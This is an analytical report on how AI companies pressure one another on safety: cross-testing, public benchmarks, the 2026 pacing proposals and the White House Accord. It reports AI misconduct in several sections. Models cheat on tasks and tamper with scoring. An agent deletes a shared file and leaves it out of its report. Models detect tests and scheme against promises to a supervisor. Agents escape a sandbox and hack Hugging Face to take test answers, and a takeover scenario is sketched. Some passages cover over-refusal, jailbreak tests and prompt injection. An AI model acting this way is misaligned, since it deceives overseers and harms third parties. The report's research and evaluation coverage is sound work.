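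A rival is often the best-informed critic, because it builds the same kind of system and knows which precautions are practical. It also benefits if its criticism does damage, whether or not the criticism is fair. Personal hostility adds to the incentive to criticise unfairly. As Ough points out in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026), Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and now calls its chief executive, Sam Altman, "Scam Altman", and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI arguing that Altman was commercialising AI too fast.

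Customers can reasonably dismiss a warning from a competitor that they would take seriously from somebody else, because a competitor may also criticise many safe models. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a rival criticises 90 percent of the dangerous models and 60 percent of the safe ones. It therefore criticises 18 dangerous models and 48 safe ones, so only 27 percent of the models it criticises are dangerous. If a neutral critic also criticises 90 percent of the dangerous models but only 10 percent of the safe ones, 69 percent of the models it criticises are dangerous.

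A critic's motives matter much less when anyone can check the claim. A company is also more believable when it reports something against its own interest, such as a competitor's model beating its own on a safety test.

### Grok 4's missing safety report

In July 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the document describing how a developer tested a model for safety. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes two researchers at rival companies who objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called launching the model with no documentation of safety testing "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI listed other developers that usually publish system cards, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek. He also complained that Grok's "companion mode" amplified the worst existing problems with emotional dependence on chatbots.

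Anyone could check whether the document existed, so it hardly mattered that Barak and Marks worked for competitors. Barak's complaint about companion mode was a judgement, so readers had more reason to wonder about his motives.

xAI's representatives did not respond when Fortune (2025) asked whether a system card existed or would be published. Fortune also noted lapses by xAI's competitors Google and OpenAI, which had both released models before publishing the system cards. But most leading laboratories had published some safety information, while xAI had disclosed no safety testing for Grok 4 or earlier versions.

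That August, xAI published its first model card (another name for a system card) and the safety policy whose honesty limit it appeared to break a week later. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch called the model card disappointing and argued that the policy would reduce risk very little, partly because the honesty test had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

The rivals' criticism may well have helped prompt xAI to publish the model card, which addressed their main complaint within weeks. The criticism explains the policy less well, because the policy was already six months overdue. If the criticism did work, it got xAI to publish documents but did not make them good, and the company's rank in the AI Safety Index later fell.

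### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

On 27 August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public API, the interface that software developers pay to use. But both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, a concession that ordinary customers can't expect.

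| OpenAI's test | What a model had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Password protection | Keep a secret when users tried to trick it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100 percent |
| Conflicting instructions | Obey the system's instructions over a user's | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 and further ahead of the rest |
| Jailbreaks | Refuse forbidden requests in disguise | o3 and o4-mini generally ahead of Claude models |
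| Factual questions, no web search | Answer correctly or admit uncertainty | Claude models refused up to 70 percent; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | Avoid forbidden actions and lies in staged tasks | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini did worse |

No model was clearly best on factual questions. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made up more information. In a test of short factual questions, Sonnet 4 refused to answer 81 percent of the music questions and got only a quarter of the rest right. Customers might prefer o3 for a quick draft, but Claude if they can't check the answers.

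For the scheming test, OpenAI and the evaluation firm Apollo Research built 13 tasks that gave a model a reason to misbehave. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool and was then put in a situation where using it would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each task 100 times per model and found almost no overall difference between the two companies' models. Individual models differed more, and results varied widely by task.

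Anthropic published the other half of the exercise on its *Alignment Science Blog*. It tested OpenAI's models in simulated situations involving misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

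OpenAI and Anthropic each published some results favorable to the other, which makes their cross-testing more credible than ordinary criticism. But OpenAI warned against direct comparisons. Its conflicting-instructions test replayed conversations that human testers had designed to trick particular OpenAI models, and it had used its own smaller reasoning models to develop almost all the scheming tasks. Claude may have done well on some of these tests because they were not designed to find its particular weaknesses.

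The automatic grading was also unreliable. It sometimes marked a polite refusal as a failure, more often for the Claude models than for OpenAI's. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude matched o3 after OpenAI accounted for these errors, which an unfriendly tester might not have looked for. Some models from both companies also detected that they were being tested, and they may behave differently when they don't detect a test.

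It isn't clear that the exercise changed either company's conduct. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing research priorities. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched before the results came out, and named no change it had made because of Anthropic's tests. As Lawfare notes, the exercise focused on publicly released models, so it came too late to affect the decision to release them.

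### The abandoned second agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic apparently did not repeat the exercise, although they came close. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had negotiated over further tests. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Each company would also have promised not to keep the other's data.

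Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Writing for investors, he suggests their lawyers may have worried that a rival testing a model would learn where its safeguards fail and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy.

These concerns are less convincing for the agreement the companies discussed, because a competitor can already buy access to a commercial model and the ban on keeping data was presumably meant to prevent copying. They are much stronger objections to testing unreleased models.

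Elon Musk proposed at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 15 September 2026 that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and leading Chinese companies let competitors test their models before release. According to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), he argued that competitors would raise the alarm if they found a problem, and that companies could start without waiting for a new regulator. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

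Musk's proposal would apply before a model's release, while its developer could still hold it back. Musk said that if a company released a model after a rival had documented a danger, its liability would be "enormous". Anyone the model harmed could cite the rival's warning in court.

Ehsan points out that the first company to volunteer for outside tests acquires a record of known risks that companies staying out avoid, which gives companies a reason not to volunteer. A rule that applied to every company would remove this disadvantage. Ehsan also worries that two dominant companies could approve each other's models in an arrangement that mainly keeps smaller competitors out.

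Rivals would also be tempted to raise false alarms, since delaying a competitor's launch by even a few weeks could be valuable. A neutral body could check the tester's evidence before anyone acted on it, but that would make the process somewhat slower, and Musk sees speed as its main attraction.

### Public testing by outsiders

An outside tester doesn't need a developer's cooperation to examine a model that is already on sale. On 1 December 2026, for example, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company writes its own tests and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

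One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task, for example by tampering with the scoring program or ignoring a limit. Gray Swan gave 20 models the same 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

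| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to Astra's or to that of Google's best model. The gap between these models and the bottom two is far too large for this uncertainty to explain. Google's results range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so a customer has to look at the particular model rather than trust or avoid a whole company.

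The ranking also depends on which risk is tested. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A business whose agents read emails from strangers might reasonably care more about that than about cheating.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker, is helping it build 12 more benchmarks. Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan co-founder, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the top four places for reward hacking. None of this shows that the results are biased. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so others can check the calculations, but they can't check whether the private questions favour one developer.

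Like Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute has found cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, it reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

The tracker is too new to have changed what companies do. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), it is meant to help developers set common standards and businesses judge the risks of particular models. Customers have more reason to act on these results than on most safety rankings, because they could be harmed themselves.

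Public tests can't cover unreleased models, and other companies usually learn about a rival's internal testing only when something goes badly wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an offline cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. Faisal reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

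Testers who want to see more than this need the developer's permission, which gives the developer some power over them. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. A company can also refuse access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites reports that the UK institute would not get to test the companies' new models, and adds that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

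Both companies are expanding their work with other evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) finds widespread doubts about how good the science is and how independent the evaluators are. A tester with inside access can find dangers that Gray Swan can't, but rivals and customers may never hear about them if the developer can edit the findings.

### Amodei's race to the top

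Companies also compete for researchers, many of whom care how their employer handles safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic uses this competition to improve the whole industry. He describes the mechanism roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic becomes known for some responsible practice.
2. A researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of it.
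3. Amodei asks the researcher to tell the other companies why they lost.
4. After a few recruits have done this, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

Amodei claims that this part of the race to the top happens "almost without fail", and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also expects other companies to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public to supervise AI better when it has detailed analyses of the risks.

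The mechanism is plausible, because a company that keeps losing good candidates for the same reason would want to fix the problem. Amodei has also spoken to many of the recruits. But he runs the company whose strategy he is defending, and he doesn't name any practice that spread this way or any company that adopted one. A company can be "interested" in a practice without adopting it. He also hears mainly from people who chose Anthropic, and less from researchers who preferred higher pay or a faster-moving laboratory.

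Some recruits may not mean what they say. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates know they have to fit Anthropic's culture, so they may cite a practice because they think it is expected. The companies they reject then get a false impression of how much the practice matters. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway. The false impression might not last, however, if a company adopts the practice and still loses the same people.

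Even sincere recruits have limited influence on companies. Suppose a rival values each additional researcher at $5 million a year. A practice that costs $20 million a year pays for itself if it attracts at least four more researchers, but a delay that costs $1 billion would have to attract 200. Competition for staff should therefore spread cheap practices more easily than expensive ones. In the safety policies that METR compared, promises that could halt a project spread less widely than the cheapest promises, though this has other possible explanations.

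Amodei also admits that while a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, its lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces others to run both races. He considers Anthropic's idea of the "top" badly inadequate, and so not worth the extra speed. Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, when the company trying to set the standard is behind.

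The disagreement is about how much extra influence Anthropic gets from leading, and whether that influence is worth the acceleration. Neither writer measures the influence or the acceleration. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases circumstances forced it to act as it did.

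### Pressure against caution

Rivals and partners can also use public criticism to discourage a precaution, as OpenAI's chief executive arguably did when he dismissed Anthropic's Mythos warning as marketing. At the same summit where Musk proposed cross-testing, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, argued that AI safety is mainly an engineering problem and that the industry should focus on building the technology safely rather than simply slowing down.

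Microsoft's criticism of Anthropic's policy on model welfare is a more complicated case. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that from 12 November it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) explains that the ban applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. The ban is a precaution, because Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake.

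Suleyman argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reports in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) that he later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous". He thinks that if developers tell models during training that their welfare matters, the models will be very hard to control.

Suleyman's argument is also about safety, since he is worried about losing control of models, while Anthropic is worried about harming them. If he is right, a rival that copied Anthropic's approach could make the industry less safe. But the ban governs what users do, and a company could forbid cruelty to its models and still train them to accept being switched off. His argument therefore applies to the ban only if developers also teach models to value their own welfare.

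Microsoft both competes with Anthropic and has invested in it, so Suleyman's motives are hard to judge. Rivals can also disagree sincerely about which direction is safer, and customers who hear both sides may not know which company to reward.

### What staff risk by speaking out

Employees can see internal decisions that rivals and public testers miss, but they also risk more by talking about them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

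The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has good reasons to protect secrets, even from an evaluator it works with, and an employee could break its rules while raising a legitimate concern. Under either account, the dismissals can discourage other staff, because it is safest to say less when they can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are part of the job and which could get them fired. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

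Employees can reduce the risk by speaking as a group, as those who signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development did. A company can't easily fire more than a thousand people across the industry for signing the same letter. But a letter that so many people can sign is unlikely to contain the details an evaluator would need to investigate a particular failed test.

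## The attempt by leading AI companies to slow down together in 2026

Between June and December 2026, the leading American AI companies tried to slow their race with one another. Each announced what it would do or support, partly in the hope that the others would follow, but they signed no binding agreement. The attempt is the largest test so far of competitive signals as a form of peer pressure.

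The two-firm example shows why rivals can't simply believe such announcements. When a careful firm can punish a rusher, a firm that plans to rush gets 2 if its rival is careful and only 1 if its rival rushes too. It therefore has a reason to promise caution it doesn't intend to practise, so that its rival will be careful. A rival learns more from steps that a rushing firm would lose too much by taking, such as delaying a valuable model.

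### From June to the staff letter

On 4 June Anthropic published a report warning that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that the company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development so that safety research and society could catch up. It also wanted laboratories to be able to verify that their rivals had slowed down too. Otherwise, it argued, the least cautious developers could catch up, and one of them might use the slowdown to get ahead in secret.

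OpenAI had taken a different position the day before. It wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules, and that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI development. Few people would object to this principle, but it lets a company continue at full speed until governments act.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before publishing its report. A company about to sell shares has a reason to look responsible but also a reason not to alarm investors with talk of a pause, so the timing is weak evidence of its motives.

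The attack on Hugging Face in July made the danger more concrete. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, escaped a sealed test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems using stolen credentials and other weaknesses, and took the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face contained the attack by itself and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

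Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that it discovered this only after the attack. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing assumes that rivals learn of a firm's progress after a delay, but that the firm itself always knows what it has built. In this case OpenAI hadn't noticed its models' behaviour, so it could not have warned its rivals about it.

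Before the attack, OpenAI had pledged to pause development if it reached the "critical" threshold in its safety policy, until it had better controls. Several outside experts thought the attack might have crossed that threshold, which raised the question of whether OpenAI would keep its promise. By late July the company had not confirmed whether the threshold had been crossed. It had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, although it had never planned to release that model.

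On 28 July employees of the leading companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. They didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to wanted companies to have the option of pausing, with a third party to support it, but didn't want a pause.

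These employees risked little by signing, but several were senior enough to affect their companies' plans. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Each company could see from the signatures that important people at its rivals shared the concern. Musk had not joined any of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown.

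### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. The essay gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown him how a group of agents could pursue a goal together, with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that was just as badly aligned could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

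Amodei had seen little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He now thought that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Dario Amodei's rivals responded to his essay the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time, and an hour later Musk quoted it and wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

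Altman promised the most. He said OpenAI would copy one of Amodei's proposals and could work on safety without first getting a new law or special antitrust treatment. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea without naming a model they would delay.

Political pressure probably contributed to this agreement, along with the rivals' influence on one another. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were demanding action on AI. Berkowitz suggests that public restraint may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Still, Musk's quick reply is some evidence that a competitor's essay can prompt a statement when earlier group letters have not.

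### What Amodei proposed

By "pacing", Amodei doesn't mean stopping training or technical progress. He means that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm this. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits a team of them. A company can do this alone, and Anthropic committed to it at once.
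2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This requires rivals to take part, and governments to help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

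The first step makes the second more practical, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can trust that its rivals are slowing down too. The third depends mostly on governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several possible international agreements from Amodei's essay, ordered from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could also test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei compares it to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

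### Embedded evaluators as a way to check promises

Evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished products. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who can read internal documents and talk to staff is harder to mislead with a selective report. The evaluator could also confirm to rivals that a company had delayed a training run, without revealing how close those rivals were to overtaking it.

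A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, but an AI company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can ask them to leave or restrict what they publish. Rivals can respond only to findings that reach them. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law requiring frontier companies to admit evaluators. Such a law would stop companies from sending evaluators away, but it would stop them from restricting what evaluators publish only if it also protected the evaluators' right to report.

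By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Altman had called the proposal a "great idea" in September and said OpenAI would follow. Less than a month later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. Whoever is right about that case, embedded evaluators will learn much less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

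Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay without promising to admit evaluators. SpaceXAI and Google later agreed to external audits under the White House Accord, but an auditor who visits to check particular controls may see far less than an evaluator who works in the building.

### Who slowed down

The companies' costliest steps were these:

| Company | Position on slowing down | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
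| Anthropic | Proposed the three-step plan | Delayed training its next model, moved staff to safety work, paused launches, admitted evaluators, adopted a 14-day wait |
| OpenAI | Endorsed pacing and promised to admit evaluators | Paused work on its most capable models in September, postponed its share sale |
| Google | Hassabis endorsed the direction | Signed the White House Accord, which asks for audits but no delay |
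| SpaceXAI | Musk endorsed the essay and proposed cross-testing | Signed the White House Accord |

Anthropic's main sacrifice was to delay pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, when the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to alignment and related work.

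Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees this as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Unlike a pause in public releases, the wait addresses the danger that a company could keep a model from customers and still use it internally to build the next one.

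OpenAI paused after one of its agents escaped from a training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, which OpenAI said came "at a real competitive cost". The pause suggests that OpenAI will accept some commercial loss to deal with a serious failure, but it is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down because a rival had.

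OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their most advanced work while continuing to expand the businesses that fund it. Postponing the share sale probably cost OpenAI less than it might seem. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. On the day its president signed the White House Accord, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before it announced its training delay.

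Some readers doubted that Anthropic was really slowing down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and now needed its computers for the next stage of their training. Another replied that someone would probably expose such a trick. The transfer of staff makes the delay more believable, and an embedded evaluator with access to Anthropic's plans could confirm whether pretraining would otherwise have started in November.

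Even if the delays were real, they don't show that signalling between rivals worked. Anthropic and OpenAI each cited their own safety problems or standards, and neither said it had slowed because the other had. The September endorsements may have made a delay feel less risky to Anthropic, but Amodei doesn't say so.

### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this estimate assumes Anthropic's other research and development continues. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

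On these figures, if Anthropic delays pretraining, it postpones dangerous AI by only about 5 to 7 percent of the length of the delay. This is plausible because pretraining is only one part of AI development. While Anthropic waits, its researchers can still improve current models, test new methods and use existing AI to speed up their work, then apply what they have learned when pretraining starts.

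The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up throughout a period of rapid AI progress. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4. Unlike a one-time delay to a training run, the wait applies to each new model, and these delays can add up because each model helps to build the next.

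Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by roughly two months and of most white-collar jobs by three and a half to five. His estimate generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement in a model. All of these figures are medians from very wide ranges. They come from the group's own model of how AI will speed up research, so even the comparison between policies depends on that model.

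Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead.

Amodei is describing what Anthropic loses from the delay, while Lifland is estimating how much later the danger arrives. A company could give up a lot of revenue and still delay the danger very little. However, Lifland's figure is small because research continues during the delay, and that research also reduces Anthropic's loss. If the company can make up most of the lost progress, its technical lead shrinks by less than six weeks, though it may still lose six weeks of sales from the finished model.

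The delay is more valuable as a signal to rivals than Lifland's figure of 2 to 3 days suggests, because a company interested only in speed would have little reason to accept it. But Anthropic would have to do much more to give safety research time to catch up.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed for their companies, as did Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

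- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They should also prevent models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and oversees the repairs.

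The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the Accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president preferred to work with the companies rather than regulate them.

The White House later added deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards those auditors will use are final.

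Companies have more reason to keep a promise to the White House than one they make only to each other, even without a legal penalty. With a common deadline, no company has to volunteer for an audit while its rivals wait. A company that misses the deadline also disappoints a government that buys its products and has already restricted some AI models. The Accord says that governments may eventually turn its measures into law.

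凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家提议限制AI模型开发，警告AI最快2027年自我加速* (2026) reports that the Democrats' victory in the November midterms may revive efforts in Congress to pass safety rules, although Trump has opposed broad limits on AI development. A company that expects a law anyway loses less by hiring an auditor early. Such a company may also hope that visible self-policing will persuade Congress to pass a weaker law, or none.

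The nuclear industry's safety body relied on a regulator that could close a plant. The Accord has government support but no comparable threat behind it, and nobody has promised to penalize AI companies that rush.

The White House also supports only part of what Amodei wanted, backing audits but not a slower pace. By Basu's summary, it is telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the matter as largely settled.

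### Sacks's challenge

Sacks had been suspicious of the companies since Amodei's first essay. Late on 12 September, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, for instance through rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

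Sacks is right that a sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a request for regulation. But in an assurance game, where each company would choose to be careful if the others did, a sincere company could fail his test because it would lose badly by being careful alone. It may reasonably ask for a rule that binds its rivals too.

Anthropic has since partly met the challenge by delaying its next model without any law or agreement. Some of Amodei's legislative proposals are also hard to explain as attempts to protect his company. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with a safety law to shield companies from lawsuits. Some worry remains, because evaluators and repeated tests would still burden a startup more than a giant company.

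### Developers outside the deal

The Chinese developers have made no similar promises, and Berkowitz notes that nothing similar was happening in China. Sacks and others argued that an American slowdown would let the Chinese developers catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them and create a serious national security risk.

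This limit makes it hard for Amodei to gain the year or two he hopes to have for safety research, because he puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. The six-week delay equals 12 to 23 percent of that lead. A two-year slowdown would therefore require either an agreement with China or measures that hold Chinese developers back.

Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while it seeks an agreement with China, and he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. But export controls could make China less willing to cooperate, and the two countries could use the hotline to report incidents but not to verify that anyone has slowed down.

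Amodei thinks an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be worthwhile, because slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. Whether he is right depends on how much safety research companies can do in the extra time, which neither he nor his critics can yet show.

### Is pacing enough?

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei asks for far too little. It doesn't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even if AI speeds up safety research. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because America's lead is much shorter than that, the group thinks a deal with China is probably necessary.

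The plan would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

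They disagree most about how hard alignment is. If a year or two of extra work would solve most of the problem, a pause would risk America's lead and delay medical advances for little benefit. If alignment would take ten years, a slowdown short enough to preserve the lead over China would only postpone a disaster slightly. It is also unclear how China would respond to a pause. The AI Futures Project hopes a pause would make a deal more likely, but China could also use the time to catch up, and no earlier American pause in AI shows which it would do.

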